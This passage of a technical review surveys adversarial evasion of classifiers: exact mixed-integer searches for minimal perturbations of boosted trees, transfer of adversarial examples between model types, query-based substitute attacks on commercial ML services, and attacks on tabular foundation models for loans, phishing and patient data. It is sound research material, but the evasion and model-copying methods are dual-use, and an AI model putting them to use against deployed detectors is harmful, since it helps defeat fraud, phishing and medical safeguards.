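Kantchelian and colleagues wrote the search for the smallest change as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints in which some variables must be 0 or 1. A standard solver first lets those variables take fractional values, which gives a lower bound on the size of the change. It then fixes them at 0 or 1 step by step and discards any branch whose lower bound exceeds the smallest change found so far. When no branches remain, that change is provably the smallest possible.

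The worked example is a single tree with two features. The root tests whether x₀ < 2. If so, the tree tests whether x₀ < 1, with leaf values of −2 if true and 1 if false. Otherwise, it tests whether x₁ < 1, with leaf values of −1 if true and 2 if false. The input (0, 3) scores −2, and the attacker needs a score of at least 0.

The program has one variable per test: p₀, p₁ and p₂ equal 1 when x₀ < 2, x₀ < 1 and x₁ < 1 hold. It also has one variable per leaf, l₁ to l₄ for the leaves −2, 1, −1 and 2, which equals 1 for the leaf that the input reaches. The constraints are:

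- p₁ ≤ p₀, since a number below 1 is also below 2.
- l₁ + l₂ + l₃ + l₄ = 1, since the input reaches exactly one leaf.
- l₁ + l₂ = p₀, l₁ ≤ p₁ ≤ 1 − l₂ and l₃ ≤ p₂ ≤ 1 − l₄, which tie each leaf to the tests on the way to it.
- −2l₁ + l₂ − l₃ + 2l₄ ≥ 0, which requires the score to flip.

The three thresholds divide the plane into six regions, and every input in a region gets the same score. The smallest change that moves an input into another region stops at that region's nearest edge, so the attacker has only six options to compare.

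| Region | p₀, p₁, p₂ | Score | Features changed (ℓ0) | Squared ℓ2 distance from (0, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₀ < 1, x₁ ≥ 1 (start) | 1, 1, 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| x₀ < 1, x₁ < 1 | 1, 1, 1 | −2 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 ≤ x₀ < 2, x₁ ≥ 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 ≤ x₀ < 2, x₁ < 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| x₀ ≥ 2, x₁ ≥ 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| x₀ ≥ 2, x₁ < 1 | 0, 0, 1 | −1 | 2 | 8 |

The last column equals 4 − 3p₀ − p₁ + 4p₂ and the ℓ0 column equals 1 − p₁ + p₂, so both are linear objectives that the solver can minimise. The smallest change that flips the prediction moves x₀ from 0 to 1, a distance of 1 in ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. In ℓ0, moving x₀ to 2 gives the same distance as moving it to 1, because ℓ0 ignores the size of a change.

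For an ensemble, the program has leaf constraints for every tree and a single score constraint on the sum of all the leaf values. Its size grows in proportion to the model's, but the solving time can grow much faster. For ℓ∞, the program has an extra variable that must be at least as large as the change to any feature, and the solver minimises that variable. An experimenter can also add constraints on the features, such as requiring that exactly one of a group of yes-or-no features is on.

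The same solver gave exact answers for the linear and piecewise-linear models. The neural network and the Gaussian-kernel SVM are hard to express in a form the solver can handle, so Kantchelian and colleagues used gradient descent for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. They used a search for ℓ0 that changed one pixel at a time and tried a grid of values for it.

### The ranking

The boosted trees and the random forest were the easiest to evade in all four norms, and negligible ℓ1 or ℓ2 changes fooled them. The Gaussian-kernel SVM appeared hardest to evade. The neural network and the piecewise-linear model performed very similarly.

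The linear model with the ℓ1 penalty was much less robust than the one with the ℓ2 penalty. An ℓ1 penalty puts most of the weight on a few pixels, so small changes to those pixels change the score a lot. This fits the ℓ1 distance formula for linear classifiers.

The tree ensembles can be soundly compared with the linear and piecewise-linear models on these images, because the solver found the true minimum for all of them. Differences in accuracy do not explain the gap, since the linear models made more errors than the trees and the piecewise-linear model had the same error rate as the forest. Linear models are also a low standard for comparison, because the one that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked got almost every altered digit wrong.

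The positions of the SVM and the neural network are less certain, because a best-effort attack can only overestimate the minimal perturbation. The network's true values could in principle be as low as those for the trees. The SVM's first place is also unproven, particularly because its γ was 0.04 and Han and Rubinstein's gradient descent already failed in most attempts to turn a 2 into a 1 at γ = 0.05. This does not prove that the attack on the 2s and 6s was weak, because the γ at which gradient descent fails differs between pairs of digits.

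In *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020) later used the exact search to find the smallest perturbations that made other XGBoost models misclassify an image. For a model of the digits 2 and 6, these averaged 0.065 in ℓ∞ and 0.183 in ℓ2. For a model of all ten digits, they averaged 0.014 in ℓ∞ (less than 4 of 255 grey levels) and 0.043 in ℓ2.

The small networks that Szegedy and colleagues attacked in 2013 failed after an average ℓ2 change of about 1.6, which is 37 times the change needed to make the ten-digit trees fail. The true ratio is probably smaller, because their attack on the networks was approximate and may have missed smaller changes.

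### Thresholds close to the input

A thousand trees of depth 4 contain up to 15,000 splits, an average of 19 for each of the 784 pixels. Trees don't split on pixels that are black in every image, so the informative pixels have more. An input is therefore likely to lie close to many thresholds. Crossing one changes a tree's output by a fixed amount, however small the change in the pixel.

Suppose an image has a score of 2, and 40 of its pixels are each 0.02 away from a threshold that lowers the score by 0.1 when crossed. The attacker can bring the score to zero by moving 20 of those pixels by 0.02 each, an ℓ2 change of 0.09. Now suppose a linear model has a weight of 0.2 on each of the same 40 pixels, so that moving one by half its range also changes the score by 0.1. Bringing the score from 2 to zero then takes a change of 0.25 to each of the 40 pixels, an ℓ2 change of 1.58.

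Ordinary training does little to prevent this, because it scores a threshold on how well it separates the training examples, regardless of how close they are to it. A 2019 method for choosing splits addresses this weakness.

Kantchelian and colleagues did not test this explanation, but later work on other models supports it. In *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025) checked 2,200 test inputs of a boosted-tree classifier and found 258 whose predicted label flipped after a small change. For 35 of these, the nearby training examples had mixed labels, so a nearby boundary was expected. For 137, the nearby training examples all had the same label, which suggests that the boundary came from the model rather than the data. The remaining 86 had too few nearby training examples to tell.

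Chandra and colleagues also searched for "glitches", places where a small increase in one feature changes the output and a further small increase changes it back. An XGBoost model for diagnosing breast cancer had one in a feature that counts dents in the outlines of cells. As that feature rose slightly, with the others fixed, the predicted likelihood of cancer dropped sharply and then jumped back up. Three oncologists confirmed that this made no medical sense. Deciding whether an ensemble has a glitch is NP-complete even for trees of depth 4, but a mixed-integer program modelled on the 2016 one found glitches in almost every model they examined. A glitch can lie far from any real input, so finding one does not prove that actual patients' results are easy to flip.

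Adversarial examples for tree ensembles also tend to change the same few features. In *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024) used the exact program to generate 10,000 adversarial examples for each of two data sets, MNIST and a web spam collection. Fewer than 10% of the features changed in more than 5% of the examples. They hypothesize that some parts of an ensemble are disproportionately sensitive, so crossing a few thresholds there shifts the prediction a lot.

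### The local-linearity explanation

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples arise because models behave too linearly. An ℓ∞ attacker can shift a linear classifier's score by an amount that grows with the number of features, even though no feature changes by more than ε. On this account, neural networks are vulnerable because their designers build them from nearly linear parts that are easy to train. As evidence, Goodfellow and colleagues showed that one step along the signs of the gradient, which is the worst possible ℓ∞ change for a linear model, also fools deep networks. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) describes this explanation as "currently generally accepted".

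Boosted trees do not fit the explanation that adversarial examples arise from a model's linearity. Their score has zero slope almost everywhere, so a linear approximation at the input predicts that a small change will have no effect. Kantchelian and colleagues concluded that boosted trees are even easier to evade than neural networks "despite their extreme non-linearity". The comparison with neural networks depends on the best-effort attack on the network, but the exact results still show that a highly nonlinear model can be more brittle than a linear one.

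Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that linear behaviour in many dimensions is "sufficient" to cause adversarial examples, and they identified linearity as the main cause in neural networks. The experiments on trees show only that linearity is not necessary, which is compatible with both claims. The results undermine the idea that making a model less linear will in itself make it more robust.

Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that some nonlinear models, such as radial basis function (RBF) networks, resist adversarial examples. These networks respond only to inputs near particular points, much as a Gaussian kernel does. Their RBF network misclassified 55.4% of adversarial digits at ε = 0.25, but they called it resistant because its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%, compared with 79.3% for a linear model. Kantchelian and colleagues thought their SVM result agreed with this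 finding, but they measured how far an input had to move to get a wrong label, not how confident the model was in that label.

*Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) questions the linear explanation on other grounds, noting that linear classifiers do not always suffer from adversarial examples. This is consistent with the distance formula, since an input is far from the boundary when its score is large compared with the weights.

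*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) tested the linear explanation on neural networks themselves. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that the input space divides into pieces and the network is exactly linear on each one. The paper introduced a way to find every piece along a straight line between two inputs. If the linear explanation were literally true, an image and its adversarial version would lie in the same piece.

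The line from the original image to the adversarial one crossed many of the network's linear pieces. In one set of normally trained networks, adversarial directions crossed a median of 1.36 times as many pieces per unit of distance as random directions. Along the line, the gradient's values differed from those at the original image by more than 250% on average. Networks trained to resist attacks had as few as one-fifth as many pieces, so the more robust networks were also more linear.

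These results rule out the literal version of the explanation. A looser version may still hold, because the gradient-sign attack uses only the direction of the gradient. The attack can work even when the slope changes a lot, as long as most of the pixel changes keep moving the score the same way.

### Adversarial boosting

Kantchelian and colleagues also tried to make the boosted trees more robust. In each round of boosting, they altered a copy of each of the 11,876 training images to worsen the current model's prediction as much as possible. They could change up to 28 of an image's 784 pixels, by any amount. They then added the altered copies, with the correct labels, to the training data for the next tree. Over 1,000 rounds, the model trained on more than 11 million altered images.

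An approximate search replaced the exact one, which was too slow for this. It repeatedly changes whichever pixel moves the score the most. To find that pixel, the algorithm goes through each tree once and records which single-feature changes would lead to which leaves, abandoning a path once it would require changing two features. In the one-tree example, it would move x₀ to 2, where the score is 2, rather than to 1, where it is 1. Both moves are the same size in ℓ0, but the move to 2 is twice as large in the other norms.

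The hardened model needed trees of depth 6 to reach an acceptable error rate. It then misclassified 0.20% of the test images, slightly fewer than the original boosted model. It appeared to be even more robust than the Gaussian-kernel SVM in ℓ0, but it was significantly less robust than the original boosted model in ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞.

The evidence that hardening improved robustness under one norm is weaker than the evidence that it reduced robustness under the other three. The exact solver was still searching after a day on the hardened model, so Kantchelian and colleagues gave it a starting solution from the approximate search and stopped it after an hour. The resulting distances may be too large, as may those for the SVM. If the hardened model's distances are too large, the harm under the other three norms is greater than measured, because the true distances are even further below the original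 model's exact minimums.

A likely reason for the trade-off is that an ℓ0 attacker can change a pixel from black to white, crossing any threshold in between. Training against such changes encourages the model to rely on more pixels, but does not push thresholds away from the inputs. An attacker who makes tiny changes to many pixels may then be able to cross more thresholds.

### Faster searches

The exact program can take a long time on large ensembles. Zhang and colleagues developed a faster attack that usually finds a change close to the smallest possible, but without a guarantee. The attack represents an input as a list of the leaves it reaches, one per tree. It starts from an input that the model already misclassifies and swaps one leaf at a time, choosing the swap that brings the input closest to the original while keeping the label wrong. It considers only trees whose thresholds keep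 the input from moving closer to the original, and it stops when no swap reduces the distance. The attack runs from 20 random starting points and keeps the best result.

Changing one leaf can change several features at once, which helps the search avoid dead ends. On ten-digit MNIST, a version that changed one feature at a time ended with an average ℓ2 change of 0.229, compared with 0.108 for a basic version of the leaf search.

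| XGBoost model | Leaf search: average ℓ∞ change and time | Exact program: average ℓ∞ change and time |
|---|---|---|
| Digits 2 and 6 | 0.097 in 0.22 seconds | 0.065 in 28.7 seconds |
| All ten digits | 0.029 in 0.24 seconds | 0.014 in 375 seconds |
| HIGGS (physics data) | 0.004 in 0.04 seconds | 0.004 in 52 minutes |

Weaker attacks can make a model look much more robust than it is. Zhang and colleagues also ran two black-box attacks that use only the model's labels. On the digits 2 and 6, one attack's changes averaged 0.277 and the other's 0.480, four and seven times the true minimum.

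Another approach is to smooth the trees so that they have a usable gradient. In *Scalable Whitebox Attacks on Tree-based Models*, Castiglione, Ding and colleagues (2022) replaced each abrupt split with a sigmoid that rises gradually across the threshold, then attacked the smoothed trees by gradient descent. More smoothing makes the gradient more useful but the copy of the original trees less accurate. They also added random noise to single features so the search wouldn't get stuck on flat stretches.

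The attack on a random forest that predicts salaries from census data could move each feature by up to 20 percentiles of its distribution. It cut accuracy from 77.6% to 7.1%, whereas random changes within the same limits cut it to 43.7%. A black-box genetic algorithm cut it to 7.6%, so access to the forest's thresholds made the attack only slightly more effective here.

Cascioli and colleagues sped up existing searches by using the fact that successful attacks keep changing the same features. After some initial attacks, their method freezes all but the most frequently changed features and prunes every branch that this makes unreachable. Any adversarial example for the pruned ensemble also fools the full one. If the pruned search fails, the method runs the full search, so it still finds any example that the full search would find. Their methods made the 2016 program and a newer heuristic search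 called Veritas 7.7 times as fast on average and up to 35 times as fast.

Exact search has become faster too, partly through work on explaining decisions. A rejected loan applicant may want to know the smallest change that would have led to approval. Finding that change is mathematically the same problem as finding a minimal perturbation. Khouna, Emine and colleagues solved it with constraint programming in *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (2026). Their method represents each numerical feature by the interval between thresholds that contains its value, and rules out impossible combinations during the search.

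The tests used ten data sets and ensembles of 100 trees of depth 5. For random forests that average their trees' scores, the method took a median of 1.4 to 11.6 seconds to find a provably smallest ℓ1 change, compared with 5.8 to 61.9 seconds for a recent mixed-integer program. Much of the advantage came from faster setup, since the two methods searched for similar lengths of time. For forests that take a majority vote, a solver for logical formulas was usually faster than either.

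An exact search can also prove that an ensemble is robust. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) applied the program of Kantchelian and colleagues to a random forest and an XGBoost model that detect attacks on computer networks. At the main budget, the program certified at least 99.8% of the attack records tested on each model, meaning that no permitted change could hide them. The attacker could alter only 42 of the 82 features, and Zaro suggests, but did not verify, that many of the splits use the other 40.

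## Attacks that carry over between model types: from MNIST digits to tabular foundation models

The exact searches for tree ensembles require every threshold in the model. An attacker without access to the thresholds can query the trees directly, as in later attacks on phishing detectors, or make adversarial examples for a different model and rely on them transferring to the trees. Biggio and colleagues had already used substitute models to attack SVMs in 2013.

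In 2016, Papernot and colleagues measured how well adversarial examples transfer between types of model. They trained five classifiers on 50,000 MNIST digits: a convolutional neural network, logistic regression, a linear SVM, a single decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an image the label of the most similar training image. A sixth classifier combined the predictions of the five by voting.

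### Making the examples

They attacked the network and logistic regression with the method of Goodfellow and colleagues, which moves every pixel by ε according to the sign of the gradient. They used the same method on the nearest-neighbour classifier after smoothing its output to give it a gradient.

Their ten-digit SVM consists of ten two-class SVMs, one per digit. To alter an image of digit k, the attack subtracts ε·w_k/‖w_k‖ from it, where w_k is the weight vector for that digit. This changes the image by an ℓ2 distance of ε in the direction that lowers the digit's score fastest. The attack needs no search, but it doesn't always find the smallest change that causes an error, because it ignores the other digits' scores. For example, take an input (2, 1) where the correct class's score is x₁ and a rival class's score is x₂. Lowering x₁ alone requires a change of 1 to reach a tie, while lowering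 x₁ and raising x₂ by 0.5 each requires an ℓ2 change of about 0.71.

For the tree, the attack starts at the leaf the input reaches, goes up to the last test and looks for a leaf with a different label on the test's other branch. If there is none, it goes up another level. Once it finds such a leaf, it changes the features tested on the way to it. In the toy mail filter, the tree labels the email with counts (3, 1) as spam because "prize" occurs at least twice and "meeting" less than twice. The other branch of the "meeting" test leads to a legitimate leaf, so the attacker raises "meeting" from 1 to 2. The algorithm does not minimise the change, but in practice it altered very few pixels.

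The attacks used an ε of 0.25 for the network, logistic regression and nearest neighbours, and an ℓ2 step of 5 for the SVM. Papernot and colleagues chose these settings to make the changes similar in size, and they report an average ℓ1 norm of 11.5%. They could not adjust the tree attack in the same way, and its changes averaged only 1.05%.

### Results across model types

The SVM misclassified 91.43% of the adversarial examples made for logistic regression, and the tree misclassified 87.42%. The neural network and the nearest-neighbour classifier were more resilient to examples made for other models. The vote among five classifiers offered limited protection, misclassifying 44.14% of the logistic-regression examples.

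Across all sources of examples, the tree's error rate ranged from 47.20% to 89.29%, the highest of any model. The neural network's ranged from 0.82% to 38.27%, the lowest. The experiment cannot establish that trees are the most fragile models and neural networks the most robust, although these figures seem to suggest it.

The perturbations were very large, at 0.25 in ℓ∞ norm. The exact search later found that a ten-digit XGBoost model fails after an average change of 0.014, about one-eighteenth of that size. At 0.25, the direct attacks of Goodfellow and colleagues had already fooled a linear classifier and a deep network on most digits. The matrix therefore measures how well large changes carry over between models, not the smallest change that fools each model.

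A single tree may also be sensitive to large changes of any kind. Most MNIST pixels are black, and a tree can separate digits by testing whether a particular pixel contains any ink. Raising many black pixels to 0.25 can change the results of these tests even if the attacker knows nothing about the tree. Testing random changes of the same size would have shown how much of the error came from the adversarial direction, but Papernot and colleagues did not report this comparison.

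The network had two advantages over the other models. It had four convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, and it was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off units. The other models were a linear SVM, a linear classifier, a single decision tree and a nearest-neighbour rule. The comparison included no fully connected network, Gaussian-kernel SVM or tree ensemble, so the results provide little evidence about XGBoost.

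The attack on the network also seems to have been weak. With full access to the network's gradient, the one-step attack fooled it at most 38.27% of the time, if the network's range includes the examples made for the network itself, as the definition of the matrix implies. An attack with many steps would probably have done better.

Another experiment in the same paper almost reverses the ranking. Papernot and colleagues split the first 50,000 training images into five sets, trained one model of each type on each set, and tested whether adversarial examples transferred between models of the same type. Logistic regression models misclassified more than 94% of each other's adversarial examples and neural networks at least 49%, while SVMs, trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers appeared more resistant. The researchers again suggest the SVM's margin and the tree's lack of a gradient as possible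 reasons.

Another explanation is the size of the changes. The SVM attack in this experiment used an ℓ2 step of 1.5, whereas the gradient-sign attack used an ε of 0.3, an ℓ2 change of up to 8.4. The examples made for trees again changed only a few pixels. Trees looked resistant to these small changes made for other trees, but fragile against large changes made for other models.

### Copying a model through its answers

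In the matrix experiment, the attacker could train on the same data as the victim model. Papernot and colleagues also tested an attacker who starts with only 100 images and can query the victim model for labels.

The attacker trains a substitute on the 100 labelled images, then makes a new version of each by moving every pixel by 0.1 according to the sign of the substitute's gradient for the label the victim gave. The victim labels the new images, and the attacker retrains the substitute on the enlarged set. Each round doubles the number of images, so the attacker has made 800 queries after three rounds and 6,400 after six.

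They refined the method by reversing the direction of the steps every three rounds, which produces more varied images, and by limiting each later round to 400 randomly chosen images. This limit stops the doubling, so six rounds take 2,000 queries.

The single tree was the hardest victim to copy. The best neural-network substitute agreed with it on 62.75% of test images, compared with 83.79% to 89.28% for the other four victims. SVMs made poor substitutes. One SVM matched 79.80% of another SVM's labels but only about 12% of the network's or logistic regression's, which is close to guessing among ten digits. The matrix showed that being hard to copy does not protect a tree from an attacker who has suitable training data.

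They then attacked models they had trained on MNIST through Amazon's and Google's online services. Both models got about 92% of the unaltered test digits right. The table gives the share of adversarial examples that each service misclassified at ε = 0.3.

| Substitute | Queries | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 800 | 87.44% | 84.50% |
| Logistic regression | 800 | 96.19% | 88.94% |
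| Neural network, both refinements | 2,000 | 95.68% | 91.57% |
| Logistic regression, both refinements | 2,000 | 95.83% | 97.72% |
| Neural network | 6,400 | 96.78% | 97.17% |
| Logistic regression | 6,400 | 96.43% | 92.05% |

Retraining the Google model with adversarial examples in its training data did not help. Adversarial examples made using a new substitute model still fooled it 94.2% of the time after three rounds and 100% after six.

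These results show that an attacker does not need to know what kind of model a service uses. But they are not evidence about SVMs or trees, because Amazon's documentation described its model as logistic regression and Google did not disclose its method.

### Why examples transfer

One explanation, from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, is that data sets contain patterns that predict the label well but that an attacker can reverse with a tiny change. They call a feature f useful if y·f(x) is positive on average, where y is +1 or −1. A useful feature is non-robust if a small perturbation can make that average negative. Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, so separately trained models are likely to learn the same non-robust ones. An attack that reverses these features in one model then works on others.

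Their main experiment tested whether adversarial changes contain real information about the classes. They altered each training photograph slightly so that a standard network would assign it a chosen wrong class, then labelled it with that class. For example, every photograph of a dog might get a small "cat" perturbation and the label "cat". To a person, the whole training set looked mislabelled. A new network trained on it still classified 43.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. On a version of ImageNet with fewer classes, the figure was 64.4%.

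They also used the network ResNet-50 to make a data set of this kind, then trained five network designs on it. The designs that learned more from it were also fooled more often by ResNet-50's adversarial examples. This supports the idea that transfer depends on shared features, though every model in the comparison was a neural network for images.

Some adversarial examples have a cause other than fragile features. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed examples that do not transfer between models and do not help a new model learn the classes. Ilyas and colleagues consider this compatible with their explanation of transfer, and they do not claim that these features cause every adversarial example.

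A second explanation concerns the models. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, start with the gradient g of the target's loss with respect to the input, and the corresponding gradient ĝ of the substitute. An ℓ2 attacker moves the input by ε along ĝ. If the target's loss is roughly linear over that distance, it rises by

ε(ĝ·g)/‖ĝ‖ = ε‖g‖cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the gradients. Suppose g = (3, 4), ĝ points along the first feature and ε = 0.1. The transferred attack raises the loss by 0.3, while a direct attack would raise it by 0.5. The target is therefore easier to fool when its own gradient is large and when the substitute's gradient points in a similar direction.

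Demontis and colleagues argue that simpler, more strongly regularised models usually make better substitutes. A very flexible model's loss can change greatly when it is trained on a different sample, so an attack may exploit a weak point that exists only in that model. Their argument fits the success of logistic regression in the 2016 matrix.

To test their account, they used SVMs with linear and Gaussian kernels, logistic regression, ridge classifiers, neural networks and random forests on the MNIST digits 8 and 9. They trained a simple and a complex version of each model on 5,900 images, and trained the substitutes on a separate 5,900. Among the models that have gradients, the simpler version of each type had smaller gradients and was less vulnerable to direct attacks. They warn against comparing gradient sizes across types, so a larger gradient in an SVM than in a neural network would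 not prove that the SVM is easier to fool.

The gradient formula does not apply literally to trees. Their gradient is almost always zero, so the formula predicts that a transferred attack will do nothing. The 2016 tree still failed, because changes of 0.25 are large enough to cross thresholds. The explanation based on shared features applies even if the target has no gradient. A network and a tree can both associate ink in a certain place with a certain digit, so an attacker who adds ink there may mislead both.

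The two explanations are compatible because models that rely on the same features often have similar gradients. They also help explain why transfer can work better in one direction than the other. *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* (2018) compares adversarial examples with random changes, a control missing from the 2016 matrix. Examples made on neural networks fooled SVMs much more often than random changes did, though less often than examples made on other SVMs. Examples made on SVMs were only slightly better than random changes at fooling networks, so attacks made on a simple substitute model may not transfer.

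Demontis and colleagues note that examples misclassified with high confidence transfer better than those that barely cross the decision boundary. The 2016 tree attack stopped as soon as it reached a leaf with another label, so its examples were less likely to transfer to other models.

Transfer from networks to trees also occurs on tabular data. *Explaining Deep Learning Models with Constrained Adversarial Examples* (2019) describes a method for advising loan applicants on which changes would alter a neural network's decision. On average over 100 runs, 86.1% of the suggested changes also altered the decision of a random forest of 100 trees trained on the same data. The test included only applicants on whom the two models had agreed. The suggested changes can be large, so this is weaker evidence that small perturbations transfer.

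### Tabular foundation models under direct attack

Tabular foundation models are neural networks trained on large numbers of synthetic tables. Given a table of labelled rows, called the context, they predict the labels of new rows without further training. They compete with XGBoost on the kind of data for which companies usually choose trees.

Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, attacked two of them, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, alongside XGBoost, a random forest and five conventional neural networks for tables. They used three data sets:

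- LCLD has about 1.2 million loans with 28 features, and the task is to predict which will go unpaid.
- URL has 11,430 web addresses with 63 features, and the task is to detect phishing.
- WIDS has 91,713 intensive-care patients with 186 features, and the task is to predict survival.

The altered rows had to remain plausible. In the URL data, for example, a hostname cannot be longer than the whole address, and an address that contains "http" must also contain a slash. LCLD had 9 such constraints, URL had 14 and WIDS had 31.

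The attack, CAA, first follows the gradient, penalizing constraint violations and repairing the row after each step. It then runs a genetic search on the rows that the gradient attack failed to change. The search looks for small changes that cause an error and satisfy the constraints. The attacker had full access to the model and its context but could alter only the test rows. The budget was 0.5, but the paper does not specify the norm.

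Djilani and colleagues measured recall, the share of positive cases (such as loan defaults) that a model identifies. The table gives recall before and after the attack.

| Model | LCLD | URL | WIDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7% → 9.0% | 97.1% → 25.2% | 70.7% → 30.8% |
| TabICL | 59.6% → 10.2% | 96.7% → 20.2% | 75.5% → 30.5% |
| XGBoost | 67.9% → 10.3% | 97.4% → 16.3% | 80.4% → 35.7% |
| Random forest | 64.6% → 27.5% | 95.9% → 48.3% | 49.3% → 11.0% |
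| Five conventional networks, range after attack | 0.0% to 52.6% | 8.3% to 56.9% | 5.5% to 63.6% |

The attacks reduced recall by similar proportions for XGBoost and TabPFNv2. Both kept about 15% of their original recall on LCLD and 44% on WIDS. On URL, TabPFNv2 kept 26% and XGBoost 17%. The conventional networks differed far more from one another than XGBoost did from TabPFNv2. On LCLD, RLN lost all its recall, while STG, which learns to ignore some features, kept 52.6%.

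The trees faced a weaker attack than the networks because the gradient stage cannot be used on them, which left only the genetic search. Djilani and colleagues found that giving this search more iterations mattered mainly on the URL data and for XGBoost and the random forest. The table therefore probably overstates the trees' robustness.

Transferred examples confirm this for the random forest on LCLD. The direct attack reduced its recall to 27.5%, but examples made by attacking VIME, one of the conventional networks, reduced it to 6.5%. These examples met the same budget and constraints, so the forest's true robust recall is at most 6.5%. Its apparent advantage over XGBoost and the foundation models on this data set was due to the weak direct attack. STG's result held up better, since no other model's examples reduced its recall below 59.8%.

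### Using foundation models to fool trees

A foundation model is a convenient substitute because an attacker can give it labelled rows instead of training it. The next table shows the recall of the two tree ensembles on examples from different sources. Lower recall means a more successful attack.

| Target and data | Unaltered | Direct attack | Made on TabPFNv2 | Made on TabICL | Best other substitute |
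|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, LCLD | 64.6% | 27.5% | 30.8% | 34.8% | 6.5% (VIME) |
| Random forest, URL | 95.9% | 48.3% | 82.2% | 86.5% | 76.3% (RLN) |
| Random forest, WIDS | 49.3% | 11.0% | 29.0% | 27.7% | 11.9% (TabNet) |
| XGBoost, LCLD | 67.9% | 10.3% | 32.7% | 36.8% | 10.2% (VIME) |
| XGBoost, URL | 97.4% | 16.3% | 53.1% | 61.3% | 46.6% (TabTransformer) |
| XGBoost, WIDS | 80.4% | 35.7% | 57.3% | 56.7% | 60.8% (TabTransformer) |

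Adversarial examples crafted on the foundation models roughly halved the recall of both ensembles on LCLD but had little effect on the random forest on URL. The foundation models were the best substitutes only against XGBoost on WIDS. On LCLD, an attacker using the right conventional network as a substitute could damage XGBoost as much as by attacking it directly.

Attacks transferred between XGBoost and TabPFNv2 in both directions. Adversarial examples crafted against XGBoost reduced TabPFNv2's recall to 28.8% on LCLD, 62.5% on URL and 50.4% on WIDS. Those crafted against the random forest transferred much less well on WIDS, where they left RLN's recall unchanged at 77.5%. They may have exploited thresholds peculiar to the forest, which would fit Chandra and colleagues' finding that many weak points in boosted trees do not reflect the training data. They may also have barely crossed the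 forest's decision boundary, since the search is designed to keep changes small.

Attacks on a foundation model are less effective when the attacker lacks its exact context, and how much less depends on the data. On WIDS, attacks reduced TabPFNv2's recall to 36.9% when the attacker's substitute model had a tenth of its context, compared with 30.8% when the substitute had all of it. On LCLD, recall was 46.0% with a tenth of the context and 9.2% with all of it.

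Djilani and colleagues also made foundation models more robust without changing their weights, by repeatedly replacing rows of the context with adversarial versions that keep their correct labels. This raised TabPFNv2's recall under attack from 9.0% to 41.2% on LCLD, from 25.2% to 69.4% on URL and from 30.8% to 51.5% on WIDS, with little effect on unaltered rows. Adversarial training of the weights achieved only 12.0%, 31.2% and 31.1%.

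### A comparison based mainly on altered training data

In May 2026, Biloš, Wilson and colleagues published a larger comparison of TabPFNv2 and XGBoost, *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, but it does not measure evasion. They altered the labelled rows that the models learn from, or rescaled the features, and retrained XGBoost on the altered data. Some of these changes amount to poisoning, and others test how a model handles different units or scales.

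Across 49 data sets, TabPFNv2 averaged 85.4% accuracy on clean data and XGBoost 82.8%. TabPFNv2 stayed ahead on average under all eight alterations. On a smaller group of 24 data sets, three of the alterations reduced accuracy by the following amounts, in percentage points.

| Alteration | TabPFNv2 | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Flipping the labels of training rows that lie close to many others | 3.9 | 4.8 |
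| Replacing each value with its rank in its column | 8.0 | 7.6 |
| Shrinking the main directions of variation and magnifying the rest | 8.3 | 11.1 |

The XGBoost results show how these tests differ from an evasion attack. A cube-root rescaling of the features did not lower its score, because a tree's splits depend only on the order of the values. Replacing values with ranks also preserves their order, but it lowered the score by 7.6 points, probably because the same value can have different ranks in the training and test rows, so a threshold learned on the training rows no longer fits the test rows.

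## XGBoost on eleven datasets, and training trees to resist perturbations, 2019

The exact search of 2016 tested boosted trees on only one pair of digits. In 2019 Chen and colleagues attacked standard XGBoost models on eleven datasets, most of them tabular, the kind of data people normally use XGBoost for. They scaled every feature to between 0 and 1 and looked for small ℓ∞ changes that would make a model misclassify an input it had classified correctly.

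On ten-digit MNIST the average change was 0.072, about 18 of 255 grey levels. The MNIST model, with 200 trees of depth 8, classified 98.0% of the unaltered test digits correctly. The average change was 0.049 on Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing), 0.024 on webspam (a collection of web pages) and 0.014 on HIGGS. A HIGGS input has 28 features, and moving each by at most 1.4% of its range was enough, on average, to change the model's prediction.

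Chen and colleagues could use the exact program, which finds the true minimum perturbation, on only five of the eleven datasets. It timed out on HIGGS and webspam, and their version handled only two classes. For the full set, they used an attack that needs only the model's predicted labels.

### An attack that sees only labels

Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, devised a search that works without gradients, scores or thresholds. A label by itself is a poor guide, because it stays the same until the input crosses the decision boundary. The distance to the boundary is a better one. For any direction θ, they define g(θ) as the smallest λ > 0 for which the model mislabels

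x₀ + λθ/‖θ‖,

where x₀ is the original input. The attack looks for the direction with the smallest g.

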